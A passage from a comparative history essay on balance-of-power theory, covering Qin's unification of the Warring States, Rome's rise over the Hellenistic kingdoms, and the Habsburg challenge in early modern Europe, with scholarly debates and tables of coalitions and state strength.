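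According to the *Shiji*, Zhao lost more than 400,000 men, most of whom Qin killed after they had surrendered. The number is hard to believe. Hui cites an estimate of about 20 million people for all seven Warring States, so a loss of 400,000 would mean that one person in fifty, including women and children, died in a single campaign. Archaeologists have found pits of skeletons near the site, so a massacre is likely, but nobody knows its scale.

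Qin then besieged Handan, Zhao's capital. Wei and Chu sent armies, and by 257 the allies had driven Qin off. In 247 five states combined under a general from Wei and pushed Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Another five-state coalition failed in 241.

From 236 Qin stopped taking territory piece by piece and tried to conquer its rivals outright. By then Han and Wei had shrunk to the size of single prefectures, and Chu and Zhao to about half their greatest extent. Qin conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. It reportedly raised 600,000 men from its own population for the campaign against Chu. It also kept paying bribes to prevent a last alliance, and each of the six states fought alone.

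The reforms that had helped the other six states survive also made them easier for Qin to govern after the conquest. Each state had spent generations building an administration, with officials, counties and tax collectors who answered to the ruler. Once the ruler was gone, Qin could put its own governors on top of the existing structure.

### When the outcome became hard to reverse

Hui calculates that Qin held about half the territory in the system in 257, and that from then on its six rivals could not match it even together. But she warns against relying on such calculations, because the coalition of 247 beat Qin. She concludes that unification became more or less inevitable only after the Wei general's dismissal.

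The later date fits the battles better. Even so, removing the threat from Qin would have taken much more than beating a Qin army. If Qin held half the land, the other six states held about a twelfth each on average, and Qi sent no troops to the coalitions of these years. To reverse the trend, the other states would have had to retake territory and hold it for years with their armies under one command throughout, and they managed such a command only once.

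After 284 BCE, Qin's rivals could delay it, but they needed both unity and luck to stop it. Much less would have been enough before then. If the coalition that attacked Qi in 284 had weakened Qi without ruining it, Qin would still have faced an equal in the east.

In the 230s, Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, thought the outcome was still uncertain. He urged the king to attack quickly because the other states might recover and form another *hezong* alliance. But he was arguing for immediate war, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting.

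### Why the rivals saw the danger late and could not copy Qin

Until the 280s the other rulers had good reason to fear another state more than Qin. Wei was the leading power until 341, followed by Qi. Every large state was seizing land when it could, so Qin's behaviour did not stand out. Hui adds that Qin claimed to want only its rightful place among the great powers, which was believable from a state that had recently lost so much to Wei. Qin's reforms were more thorough than those of other states but not different in kind, so they caused little alarm.

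By the time the danger from Qin was plain, its rivals were too weak to respond. Hui borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's point that people in trouble have the strongest motive to innovate but the least means. Reform takes years to take effect, and a state that has just lost an army and a third of its farmland lacks the time and tax revenue for it. Qin slowed recovery further by killing enemy soldiers in large numbers. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up territory without a fight.

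Domestic resistance was a further obstacle. In 381, nobles in Chu killed the reformer Wu Qi as soon as the king who protected him died, and much of his programme lapsed. Shang Yang also died violently in 338 after losing his patron, but the next ruler of Qin kept his reforms.

The philosopher Han Fei, who saw the last decades of the Warring States, thought both policies open to the smaller states would ruin them. A state that submitted to Qin would lose its land bit by bit, and one that kept rescuing weak neighbours would exhaust itself. His argument was reasonable for a single state late in the period, but no coalition could form if every ruler accepted it.

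### Why coalitions stopped Wei and Qi but not Qin

Qi Haixia objects that the other states did repeatedly try to balance against Qin, and asks why they did it so half-heartedly. Qi Haixia's explanation is that rulers in the Warring States period followed a rule of conduct. A ruler could annex a middling state, or force a large one to hand over some cities, without provoking everyone, but violently annexing a major power was taboo. Wei broke the taboo when it attacked Zhao and Han, and the state of Qi later broke it too, so both met determined coalitions. For a long time, Qin was careful to demand only pieces of territory. Later it befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones, which kept Qi and Chu calm.

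Qi Haixia lists eleven coalitions, with a judgement on whether each target had violently annexed a large state and whether the coalition succeeded. Sorted by those two judgements, the list looks like this:

| | Coalition succeeded | Coalition failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Target had violently annexed a large state** | 353 and 342 (against Wei), 284 (against Qi), 259–257 (against Qin) | 274 (against Qin) |
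| **Target had not** | 298–296, 287 and 247 (all against Qin) | 318, 294–286 and 241 (all against Qin) |

Coalitions succeeded in four cases out of five when the target had broken the rule and in three out of six when it had not. The difference is in the expected direction, but with eleven cases it could easily be chance. The coding is also debatable. Qi Haixia counts four successes among the eight coalitions against Qin, while Hui counts three, and "success" covers both the near-destruction of Qi and campaigns that only pushed Qin back for a few years.

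The rule explains the years before 284 better than those after. Qin surely crossed the line when it took half of Chu in 279, yet the next coalition on the list, in 274, consisted only of Wei and Qi. Exhaustion seems to explain that small coalition better. Qi Haixia concedes that by this stage the six states no longer had the strength to stop Qin, so the two accounts largely fit together. Restraint kept Qin out of serious trouble while it was still vulnerable, and afterwards its rivals were too weak to threaten it even when it provoked them.

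Qi Haixia also stresses the absence of a reliable organiser. Britain paid for coalitions against Napoleon and held them together. The state of Qi was best placed to do the same, as a rich power on the edge of the system with a history of leadership. It had stopped Wei twice and joined two successful coalitions against Qin. But after five states invaded it together and nearly destroyed it, Qi had little reason to save its neighbours, and it stayed neutral while Qin conquered the other five major states. Qi passed the buck to states that were already losing and was eventually left without allies.

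Two other scholars whom Qi Haixia cites look for the cause inside the states. The sociologist Zhao Dingxin disputes Hui's claim that Chinese rulers strengthened themselves from the start, arguing that their early measures often weakened them. The division of Jin among its own great families supports his point, which does not affect Hui's account of Qin after 356. The political scientist Jørgen Møller holds that strong privileged groups constrained European rulers, while Chinese rulers met no comparable resistance. This is compatible with Hui's argument, because Shang Yang's reforms removed such a group from power.

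### Geography and culture

In the second century BCE, the Chinese writer Jia Yi credited Qin's success to its location. Mountains and the Yellow River shielded its homeland, so it could attack eastwards without much fear of invasion. In 316 it conquered the Sichuan basin, which gave it more farmland and a river route into Chu. According to Pines, Sima Qian replied that the terrain alone could not account for the victory and that Heaven must have helped. Location mattered, but Qin had held much the same territory while it was losing to Wei. Geography can explain why Qin survived its bad years, but not why they ended soon after 356.

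Another geographical argument is that open plains made China easy to unite, while mountains and seas kept Europe divided. Economists have tested this claim with a simulation known as the fractured-land model. Hui doubts this explanation because the lands that Qin united contain several mountain ranges and great rivers, which had helped independent states to form. She is also sceptical that a common culture made unity natural, since Europeans shared a religion and a learned language but did not end up in one empire.

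Pines makes a more precise case for culture. He thinks the Warring States were growing apart, much as European states later did. They built long walls against each other, checked travellers and goods at the border, and had laws that treated natives and foreigners differently. Ordinary people came to hate the enemy. One Qin soldier stationed in conquered Chu warned in a letter home that the new territories were full of "bandits". But the thinkers of the period, who disagreed about nearly everything else, agreed that "stability is in unity" and that only a single ruler could end the wars. Pines knows of no political or historical text from the period that defends the permanent independence of a particular state. Some poems from Chu are the only notable works to express local loyalty.

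Later editors could have removed such texts, since most surviving books passed through scholars who served the empire. Pines answers this objection with manuscripts that imperial editors never touched, because they lay in Chu tombs until modern times. These manuscripts contain no patriotic history of Chu either.

Shared belief in unity probably helped Qin, though its main effect came after 221 BCE. Talented men moved freely to Qin's court from other states, as Shang Yang and Li Si had done, and felt no disloyalty in planning the conquest of their homelands. The belief does much less to explain why the other kings failed to unite against Qin. They ignored the philosophers on most subjects, and a ruler who believes that the world should have one master usually hopes to be that master. The belief would also have helped any conqueror equally, so it cannot explain why Qin succeeded where Wei and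 Qi had failed.

### Annals, anecdotes and tombs

In *To Rule All Under Heaven*, a 2026 interview on the Sinica podcast, the historian Andrew Meyer described the sources for this period as rich but in a troubled state, because Qin purged the records of the states it had conquered. For long stretches the *Shiji* is the only surviving narrative, and Sima Qian wrote it a century or more after the events. His other main sources were collections of stories about clever advisers. The best known, the *Stratagems of the Warring States*, reached its present form only in the first century BCE.

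Some of these stories are certainly wrong. The *Shiji* makes Su Qin, the most famous champion of *hezong*, a contemporary of Zhang Yi in the late fourth century. But a silk manuscript that archaeologists found in a tomb at Mawangdui in 1973 contains letters in Su Qin's name that date from the 280s. Many historians now think that he was then a secret agent for Yan, working to ruin Qi, Qin's chief rival. If they are right, his work helped Qin, although tradition made him the hero of resistance to it.

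Pines tested Sima Qian's *Shiji* against tombs and inscriptions and found that Shang Yang's reforms did transform Qin, as Sima Qian wrote, but moved it away from Zhou culture. Sima Qian described early Qin as a remote, half-barbarian place that the other states shunned and that the reforms civilised. Yet before the reforms, Qin's nobles followed the Zhou court's burial customs as strictly as anyone, and inscriptions record visits by the Zhou king. After the reforms, the traditional ritual bronzes almost vanish from Qin's graves, and texts from other states start to describe Qin as savage.

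The evidence for Hui's theory is uneven. Graves and excavated legal texts support her account of the reforms, and no one doubts the sequence of conquests. The accounts of tricks and bribes come mostly from storytellers, who liked to credit great events to one clever speech. Two of them, about crises in 260 and 247, are suspiciously similar, since in both Qin uses bribery and rumour to get an enemy general removed. Such episodes are plausible, because courts do dismiss good commanders and Qin did use spies and bribes. But even without the anecdotes, the reforms, the wars among the other six states and the ruin of Qi are enough to explain most of Qin's rise.

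### The fall of Qin and the return of the empire

The First Emperor pulled down the walls inside his new realm and imposed one system of administration, law, coinage, measures and script (Pines, *Another Life of the First Emperor*). He also kept expanding. Hui observes that, with no rival states left, the rising cost of expansion constrained Qin instead of the balance of power. Campaigns on several distant frontiers cost more than they brought in, and Qin's subjects supplied the taxes, labour and soldiers for them. When obedience might well mean starvation or death, rebellion added little risk. The emperor died in 210 BCE, and revolts spread across the country the following year.

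Within months, the rebels restored the kingdoms of Chu, Zhao, Qi, Yan, Wei and Han, often under kings from the former royal families. People in Chu had a saying that Chu would destroy Qin even if only three Chu households survived, and commanders from Chu did lead the war. Qin surrendered in 206, and the Chu general Xiang Yu divided its empire among eighteen kings. Qin's conquests had therefore not yet eliminated the states it absorbed, and China again had a multistate system for about four years.

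One of the eighteen kings, Liu Bang, defeated Xiang Yu in 202 and founded the Han dynasty, which is unrelated to the old state of Han. He ruled from Qin's heartland and took over many of its institutions. Hui argues that the First Emperor's bureaucracy made rebuilding an empire much easier than creating one had been. The belief in unity that Pines describes also helped, since few educated people wanted the separate kingdoms to last.

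The early Han emperors were more cautious than Qin. They governed the west directly but left much of the east to subordinate kings, most of whom were soon members of Liu Bang's family. Over the next century, the emperors took back real power from these kingdoms. Later dynasties fell and China sometimes broke up for long periods, but rulers kept reuniting it. *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, reports that between 1000 and 1799 Europe had an average of nearly 85 sovereign states and China had 1.5.

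## Rome and the Hellenistic kingdoms, 230–30 BCE

In 230 BCE Rome controlled most of Italy, Sicily and Sardinia, and had never sent an army across the Adriatic. The Greek cities and the Hellenistic kingdoms lay on the other side. Alexander the Great's generals had made these kingdoms out of his empire after he died in 323. By 30 BCE Rome had ended all the large ones. It usually dominated a state for decades before governing it, so defeated states had much longer to recover than those that Qin or Persia conquered. Rome first sent a large army east because Greek states had asked for help against two nearby kings.

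### Three kingdoms in rough balance

From 281 BCE the eastern Mediterranean had three great powers: Egypt under the Ptolemies, Macedon, and the Seleucid kingdom, which stretched from western Turkey to Central Asia. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) gathers modern estimates of their strength.

| | Yearly revenue in talents of silver | Population | Army when mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|
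| **Egypt** | 14,800 | 7 million | 70,000–75,000 |
| **Seleucid kingdom** | 11,000 | 14 million | 60,000–70,000 |
| **Macedon** | 200 | 3 million | 40,000 |

The figure for Macedon's revenue leaves out plunder and other irregular income. At a drachma a day, 200 talents would have paid 40,000 soldiers for only a month.

The Seleucids and Ptolemaic Egypt fought four wars between 274 and 217, mainly over southern Syria. Egypt was stronger than either the Seleucids or Macedon for most of this time, and those two had an understanding against it. But Macedon, which the sea protected, mostly left the Seleucids to oppose Egypt. Egypt paid Greek cities and rebels to keep both rivals busy.

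Each of the kings hoped to reunite Alexander's empire, and none wanted a balance. Arthur Eckstein's *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006) rejects the older view that they came to accept limits on their ambitions after about 280, according to a 2009 review in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*. If he is right, the period supports Waltz rather well, since three ambitious states kept each other in check for almost eighty years without meaning to. But this depended on all three staying strong and on no outsider being stronger.

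### Philip's treaty with Hannibal

Rome and Carthage, both outside the Hellenistic system, fought each other from 218 to 201. In 217, while the Carthaginian general Hannibal was winning battles in Italy, Philip V of Macedon held peace talks with the Aetolian League, a federation in central Greece. A delegate named Agelaus warned that whoever won the western war would come to Greece next. In Polybius's *The Histories*, he speaks of clouds gathering in the west and begs Philip to stop wearing the Greeks down. Polybius was a Greek politician whom the Romans held in Italy for about 17 years. He wrote more than half a century after the speech, so he may have sharpened a prediction he knew had come true.

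Agelaus also suggested that a king who wanted action might watch Italy and join the contest for rule over the whole world when the moment came. Novoscriptorium's *The Peace of Naupactus (217 BC)* (2020) relates that his audience was ready for peace, especially Philip, because the speech suited what he already wanted. Agelaus was warning about a future hegemon, but Philip could equally hear the speech as an invitation to become one.

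In 216 Hannibal destroyed a huge Roman army at Cannae, and the next year Philip V of Macedon made an alliance with him. Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, attributes Philip's delay in making the alliance to the death of the previous Macedonian king, Philip's indecision and the war with the Aetolians. The treaty, preserved by Polybius, required Philip to help Carthage until Rome was beaten, but set no date or number of troops. Once defeated, Rome would have to give up Corcyra (modern Corfu) and its other footholds across the Adriatic, and promise never to attack Philip. If the Romans ever made war again, the allies would help each other. Both sides therefore expected Rome to survive as a weaker power. This was external balancing with a limited aim, and Philip chose a good time for it, since much of southern Italy had just gone over to Hannibal.

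Philip never reached Italy. His fleet could not face Rome's, and in 214 he burned his ships and retreated overland when a Roman squadron appeared. Rome then found allies among Philip's neighbours, including the Aetolians, Sparta and Pergamon, a kingdom in western Turkey. Eckstein (2009), in *The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic*, argues that Rome only wanted to keep Philip too busy to join Hannibal. The strategy worked and required little Roman effort. The Aetolians felt let down and made a separate peace in 206, and Rome settled with Philip a year later.

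Carthage also had trouble with Hieronymus, the teenage king of Syracuse. He first proposed dividing Sicily with Carthage at the river Himeras, then demanded the whole island. Polybius reports that the Carthaginians thought him unstable but agreed to everything to keep their chance in Sicily. He reigned for only thirteen months. Rome's enemies in these years all wanted it weaker, but each was fighting for its own territory, and none of Carthage's partners sent an army to join Hannibal in Italy.

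### The appeal of 201

Egypt began to fall apart in 207, when a revolt spread through the Nile valley. Ptolemy IV died in 204 and left the throne to a small child, and rival ministers fought for control of Alexandria. Theorists disagree about what should happen next in a system of three powers. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that the third power will always rescue a state under attack, because it could never make up for the attacker's gain. Motin expects the two stronger states to race to seize the weakest one's possessions, since each fears that the other will take everything. Philip and the Seleucid king Antiochus III acted as Motin expects. They secretly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions and attacked in 202.

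Antiochus invaded southern Syria, and Philip seized cities around the Aegean. Pergamon and the island republic of Rhodes, normally bitter rivals, allied against Philip. Athens joined them and asked Egypt for help, but the Egyptians had none to spare. In the autumn of 201, envoys from Egypt, Rhodes, Pergamon and Athens came to Rome to ask for protection against the kings. Eckstein knows of no earlier case in which four states made such a plea together.

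These states were balancing in the strict sense. They acted against two kings who might have dominated the whole Greek world, and they sought outside help only when their own alliance proved too weak. They also understood the risk of involving Rome, whose motives a Rhodian envoy had publicly attacked in 207. But Philip's army was close and Rome lay beyond the Adriatic, so Rome seemed "the least threatening great power", in Eckstein's phrase, as quoted in the blogger ahorbinski's notes on his 2006 book. An outsider can restore a balance of power and then withdraw, as Russia later did in Europe. Rome withdrew its troops from Greece in 194 but returned two years later.

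Eckstein's central finding is that the Greek states balanced against the nearest danger with the best means they had, and so brought in Rome, which eventually ruled them. This is awkward for balance-of-power theory, because the Greeks did not ignore the threat or try to profit from it. The coalition that ruined Qi in 284 BCE had made a similar mistake, but its members had Qin nearby, while most Greeks had hardly dealt with Rome.

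Some scholars have suspected the envoys of inventing or exaggerating the pact between the kings. Eckstein thinks an inscription from Bargylia, in south-western Turkey, proves them wrong. What the envoys said is less certain, because Polybius's account of the debate in Rome is lost. Eckstein reconstructs the debate from Polybius's remark elsewhere that Fortune alerted the Romans to the kings' behaviour, and from later writers who mention warnings about the pact.

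### Why an exhausted Rome agreed

Rome had good reasons to refuse. Summaries of the Roman historian Livy put the number of adult male citizens at about 270,000 before the war with Hannibal, 137,000 in 209 BCE and 219,000 near the end of the war. Eckstein infers that Rome had lost a third of the men available for its army. The drop from the first figure to the last is about a fifth, and the figure for 209 may omit soldiers serving abroad. Eckstein concedes that the exact numbers are unreliable, but nobody doubts that the losses were enormous.

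Rome also faced a war much closer to home. In the summer of 201 the Boii, a Celtic people of northern Italy, defeated a Roman army and killed 7,000 men, according to Livy. The next year the Celts destroyed the Roman colony of Placentia and besieged another, Cremona. A consul who wanted military glory could have found it a few days' march from the Apennines. Rome had so little interest in Greece that the senators still needed a basic geography lesson in the third year of the war there.

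When the Senate proposed an ultimatum to Philip, the citizens' assembly rejected it by a large margin. The tribune Quintus Baebius accused the senators of starting one war after another. The consul Sulpicius Galba then told the citizens that they could fight Philip now in Macedonia or later in Italy, where they had fought Hannibal. The assembly approved the ultimatum on a second vote.

Galba appealed to fear, and the envoys could make that fear seem reasonable. At Raphia in 217 the Seleucid and Egyptian armies had together numbered 150,000 men. Eckstein estimates that Antiochus with Egypt's resources might have become three times as strong as Carthage under Hannibal. Senators also paid for the war themselves, because the state put off repaying earlier loans that many of them had made. This supports Eckstein's view that they were sincerely worried.

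He adds a cause that modern readers tend to miss. Greeks and Romans admired a strong state that came to "help the wronged", a stock phrase in Greek speeches and treaties, and thought it especially noble to help those who had not been friends. Polybius took this for granted. He and his father even described Rome as doing its duty when it listened to Spartan complaints against their own federation, the Achaean League. Three of the four states that appealed in 201 had recently tried to arrange a peace in Greece that would have harmed Rome. The fourth, Pergamon, had helped the Romans fetch a sacred stone that an oracle said would drive Hannibal from Italy, and many senators must have felt grateful to it.

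The ideal explains why the request seemed proper better than it explains the decision. Powerful states praised it most, and the Athenians had used it as a cover for their attempt to conquer Sicily in 415 BCE. It did not persuade the Roman voters, who agreed only after being warned that Italy might be invaded. Eckstein himself thinks fear mattered most.

### Was Rome unusually aggressive?

In *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979), the historian William Harris argued that Roman nobles needed war for wealth, fame and office, and that poorer citizens wanted plunder and land. In his account, Rome's alliances in Italy also required regular campaigns, because joint fighting held them together. On this view, Rome would have attacked the Greek world sooner or later, and the envoys of 201 only gave it an excuse.

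Eckstein (2008), in *Rome Enters the Greek East*, accepts the strong evidence for Rome's militarism. A man had to serve in ten campaigns before he could run for even the lowest office. Between 230 and 188, an average of about 13 per cent of male citizens served in the army each year. But Eckstein objects that one cannot call Rome exceptional without comparing it with its rivals. Twelve of the first fourteen Seleucid kings died in battle or on campaign. At least one of the great Hellenistic kingdoms was at war in all but four years from Alexander's death to 160. Polybius, who had seen both armies fight, wrote that Macedonians enjoyed war like a banquet, but he never described the Romans that way.

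In Eckstein's view, the state system made Rome and the Hellenistic kingdoms alike. The Mediterranean had no enforceable law and no permanent embassies, so states learned little about each other between crises and assumed the worst, and those that could not fight disappeared. He also doubts that ambition drove the Senate's votes for war. Around half of its 300 or so members would never rise beyond the lowest office, so they had no prospect of commanding an army and little reason to start a war that would benefit a rival.

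Reviewers accept much of Eckstein's argument, but not all of it. The 2009 review in Bryn Mawr Classical Review finds that he refutes the claim that Rome won because it was exceptionally warlike, but objects that he treats each state as a single decision-maker. If Galba did give the speech warning of an invasion, he seems to have exaggerated the danger to win votes. Eckstein's book also stops in 188 BCE, before Rome's third war against a nearly helpless Carthage and Caesar's conquest of Gaul. Fear explains such wars poorly, because Rome no longer had an equal.

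The debate has since become rather bitter. *Rome Enters the Greek East* (2013), a Bryn Mawr Classical Review piece on the reissued 2008 book, reports that Christopher Smith and Liv Yarrow, who are closer to Harris, accuse Eckstein of presenting realism as more unified than it is and of dismissing its critics. Paul Burton, a former student of Eckstein's, thinks Eckstein gives too much weight to violence and too little to the friendships Rome built with other states.

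Eckstein's account is more convincing for 201, when Rome was tired and divided, while Harris's better fits the wars after 168. For balance-of-power theory, however, Eckstein's comparison of Rome with the other large states matters more than the senators' motives. If all of these states were equally aggressive, Rome's aggression gave the others no special reason to unite against it and cannot explain why Rome won.

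### From hegemony to direct rule

In 197 the Roman general Flamininus defeated Philip at Cynoscephalae, in Thessaly. Philip had to leave Greece and give up most of his fleet, but he kept his throne. In 196 Flamininus declared the Greek cities free. The Aetolians, who had fought on Rome's side and wanted a larger reward, invited Antiochus into Greece in 192. The Romans drove him out and beat him again in western Turkey. Under the treaty of Apamea in 188, Antiochus gave up his lands there, his elephants and nearly all his warships, and agreed to pay 15,000 talents, more than his kingdom's annual revenue at its height.

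Rome kept none of the land and gave most of it to Pergamon and Rhodes. Eckstein dates the change from anarchy to hierarchy to this treaty. Rome now headed an order that kept the Greek world fairly peaceful until 171.

Perseus, Philip's son, rebuilt Macedon's army but lost it at Pydna in 168. The Romans abolished his monarchy and divided the country into four republics. In the same year the Seleucid king Antiochus IV was close to taking Alexandria when a Roman envoy handed him an order to leave Egypt. When Antiochus asked for time to think, the envoy drew a circle around him in the sand and told him to answer before he stepped out of it. Antiochus withdrew. Rome could now decide whether a king made war, even though it had no soldiers in Egypt and governed no Seleucid territory.

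Rome imposed direct rule gradually. After a pretender led a revolt in Macedonia, Rome made it a province in 148. Two years later one Roman army crushed the Achaean League and destroyed Corinth, while another destroyed Carthage. The governor of Macedonia then supervised most of Greece. In 133 the last king of Pergamon died without an heir and left his kingdom to Rome, which had to put down a rebellion before it could take control. Pompey annexed what was left of the Seleucid kingdom in 64, and Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, took Egypt in 30.

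| | Became dependent on Rome | Lost its independence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Macedon** | 197, after Cynoscephalae | 148 | 49 |
| **Carthage** | 201, by its peace treaty | 146 | 55 |
| **Pergamon** | 188, by the settlement of Apamea | 133 | 55 |
| **Seleucid kingdom** | 188, by the treaty of Apamea | 64 | 124 |
| **Egypt** | 168, when Rome saved it from Antiochus IV | 30 | 138 |

Roman hegemony lasted from about 50 to almost 140 years, depending on the kingdom. The starting dates are debatable, particularly for Pergamon, which had chosen Rome's friendship long before. Hegemony suited the Senate, which had few officials to send abroad and could collect war indemnities without the cost of governing. After the plunder from Macedon arrived in 167 BCE, Roman citizens stopped paying the tax that had funded their wars.

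This interval was long enough to be a fair test of Waltz's prediction that the balance will return. Perseus and later Mithridates of Pontus, a kingdom on the Black Sea, tried to break Rome's hold. Mithridates took his best opportunity in 88, when Rome was fighting its own Italian allies, and overran western Turkey and much of Greece. He fought three wars against Rome in 25 years and lost. The Seleucids lost Iran and Mesopotamia to the Parthians, so Pompey annexed only a remnant of their kingdom. The balance did not return while these kingdoms lasted, and Roman hegemony weakened them until Rome could annex them with little effort.

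### Why Rome's opponents fought one at a time

Philip and Antiochus were partners in 202, but Antiochus did not help Philip when the Romans attacked. He was busy taking southern Syria from Egypt and then cities in Turkey, some of which had belonged to Philip. Rome was cautious in its diplomacy with him until it had beaten Philip.

In Rome's next war, against Antiochus III, Philip helped a Roman army march through his territory to reach Antiochus. In return the Romans freed his son, whom they held hostage, and cancelled the rest of his war indemnity. Carthage offered the Romans grain and ships. Hannibal, an exile at Antiochus's court, asked for a fleet and about 11,000 men to invade Italy again, but the king preferred to use his forces in Greece. While Perseus fought Rome alone between 171 and 168, Antiochus IV took the opportunity to invade Egypt.

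Motin gives an example of why helping the strongest state is usually a mistake. Three states have strengths of 9, 6 and 3, so the two weaker ones can match the strongest by combining. If the weakest instead helps the strongest destroy the middle one, the two survivors might end with 13 and 5. The weakest would gain 2 points but have nobody left to combine with. Philip made much the same choice in 190, but it was not foolish, because Antiochus had abandoned him a few years earlier and refusing the Romans might have meant facing another invasion alone.

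The French philosopher Montesquieu thought that Rome worked to keep its enemies divided, using the Aetolians against Philip, then Philip and others against Antiochus, and turning on each helper once Rome no longer needed it. *The Paradox of Great Powers* (2019) concludes from Montesquieu that alliances result from deliberate strategy rather than forming automatically. Rome did divide its enemies in this way, much as Qin made separate deals with its neighbours, but Montesquieu credits the Senate with more foresight than it probably had. Eckstein describes the senators of 201 BCE as acting without a clear plan, and the rivalries they exploited were older than Rome's interest in Greece.

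Distance also made it harder to balance against Rome. Carthage, Macedon and the Seleucid kingdom could combine only by sea, and by 188 Rome had destroyed or confiscated most of their warships. Their best chance to combine was in 215, when Hannibal was undefeated in Italy. But the Seleucids were then fighting a rebel in Turkey, and few people in the east could have guessed that Rome would survive Cannae, let alone become the main danger. Thirty years later everyone could see Rome's power, but the states that might have resisted it had each already lost a war to Rome.

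### Where Rome's soldiers came from

Rome's greater ability to keep fighting after heavy losses mattered more to the outcome than any single battle. At Cynoscephalae, Philip lost about 13,000 of his roughly 25,000 men, killed or captured. He had called up sixteen-year-olds to fill the ranks and could not replace the army, so he asked for peace. Rome had lost several times as many men at Cannae but refused to negotiate with Hannibal.

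Much of Rome's strength came from the Italian states it had defeated. Rome usually let them keep their own laws and local governments and took no tribute. Instead, each state had to supply and pay soldiers, who shared in the plunder. According to Polybius, the allies matched each legion's infantry and supplied three times its cavalry. For Cannae, Rome raised eight legions instead of the usual four, about 90,000 men including the allied troops.

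In 225, when Rome feared a Celtic invasion, it listed all its available men. Polybius gives a total of more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. About 273,000 of these were citizens, including the people of Campania. The Latins, Rome's neighbours and closest allies, could provide 85,000 men, and the Samnites, who had fought Rome for decades, could provide 77,000. Polybius wanted to show how bold Hannibal had been to attack such a power with fewer than 20,000 men, and some historians suspect that he counted twice the soldiers already in the field. Even if his total was a third too high, Rome could draw on about half a million men, while the largest Hellenistic armies had some 75,000. Comparing Rome's potential recruits with armies in the field overstates its advantage, but the reserves were what mattered after a defeat.

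Rome also turned many former enemies into citizens. It gave some Italian communities full citizenship and others citizenship without a vote, and it founded colonies on conquered land. Greek cities rarely gave citizenship to outsiders. Eckstein regards this as the one way in which Rome was exceptional, and a 2009 reviewer found the explanation persuasive. Cumulation, the use of conquered resources for further expansion, was therefore high in Italy, and Rome achieved it without Assyria's deportations or Qin's officials in every village.

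Hannibal tested Rome's alliance system by inviting its Italian allies to desert. Capua and much of the south did, but the Latins and most of central Italy stayed loyal. By 209 BCE, twelve of the thirty Latin colonies said they had no more men or money to give, but the rest kept supplying both. The allies finally rebelled in 91 BCE, mostly because Rome had stopped sharing its citizenship, and Rome ended the war largely by granting it.

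At least one rival, Philip V of Macedon, saw the value of Rome's readiness to grant citizenship. Around 215 he wrote to the Thessalian city of Larissa and urged it to enrol more citizens, pointing out that the Romans gave citizenship even to freed slaves and had in this way founded almost seventy colonies. But he was asking one city to do on a small scale what Rome had done across Italy for more than a century. Emulation could also be dangerous for a king who ruled a conquered people. Ptolemy IV armed 20,000 native Egyptians before the battle of Raphia, and Polybius thought the victory made them unwilling to obey him. Copying Roman equipment was easier than making subjects into citizens, and Antiochus IV equipped 5,000 men in the Roman style for a parade in 166.

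Rome's form of government may partly explain why it could be so open. Matsusaka (2026) describes a republic in which all free adult men could vote, assemblies passed the laws, and at least two men held each office, usually for a fixed term and without re-election. Tribunes could veto the acts of other officials. Assemblies voted in groups, which gave the rich more weight, but the men who would do the fighting still had a say in whether to fight. In 200 BCE, the assembly at first rejected the Senate's proposal for war with Macedon.

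Machiavelli argued that a republic had to choose between peace at home and expansion. In his account, Sparta and Venice kept order by shutting out foreigners or by not arming the common people, and so could not hold an empire. Rome armed its people and admitted newcomers, and accepted constant quarrels at home in order to expand. *'A Republic for Expansion'* (Deudney 2007) takes up this tradition and links the Roman constitution to the empire and to balance-of-power theory. The Roman case exposes a gap in Waltz's version of that theory, which sets aside the internal arrangements of states. Rome's division of power among its own officials did nothing to preserve a balance abroad and, if Machiavelli was right, helped to destroy one.

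Long campaigns overseas had made soldiers more loyal to their generals than to the Senate, and from 49 BCE those generals fought for control of the state. Deudney writes that the American founders saw this collapse of Rome's constitution as a problem to solve. The civil wars gave the remaining kingdoms a last chance to break away while Rome was divided. Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt, instead used her ships and treasury to support one Roman commander, Mark Antony, and lost her kingdom when Octavian defeated him.

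## Early modern Europe, where no state absorbed the rest, 1495–1815

After the western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, nobody reunited its lands. Strong states still conquered weak ones. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. But several great powers survived, whereas in China only Qin did.

The European half of Hui's comparison covers 1495 to 1815. In March 1495, Spain, the Pope, the Holy Roman Emperor, Venice and Milan allied to drive the king of France out of Italy, which drew the major states into a single system. The period ends with Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in 1815. In between, the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each grew strong enough for other rulers to fear a "universal monarchy", then the term for rule by one monarch over all Europe.

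### The Habsburgs

The Habsburgs gained most of their lands by marriage and inheritance, which were hard for their neighbours to oppose by forming a coalition. Between 1506 and 1519 Charles V inherited the Netherlands, Spain, southern Italy, Spain's first American colonies and Austria. He then won election as Holy Roman Emperor, the overlord of several hundred German states, by paying the electors and their advisers about 850,000 florins. The Fugger bank of Augsburg lent him most of the money.

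France, which now had Habsburg land on three sides, became Charles V's main opponent. Charles's army captured the French king, Francis I, at Pavia in 1525, and the next year France, the Pope, Venice, Florence and Milan allied against him. Francis also sought help from the Ottoman sultan, whose fleet spent the winter of 1543 in the French port of Toulon. Henry VIII of England fought on Charles's side in the 1520s and again in the 1540s. Genoa joined Charles in 1528 and brought him galleys and bankers.

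In 1547 Charles defeated the Protestant princes of Germany with the help of one of them, Maurice of Saxony, whom he rewarded with a relative's land and title. Five years later Maurice allied with France and nearly captured Charles. Charles gave up his thrones in 1555 and 1556. His son Philip II received Spain, the Netherlands, Italy and the colonies, and his brother Ferdinand kept Austria and became emperor. Charles's enemies seldom acted together, but he always had too many of them to finish one war before the next began, which Assyria's kings had usually managed to do.

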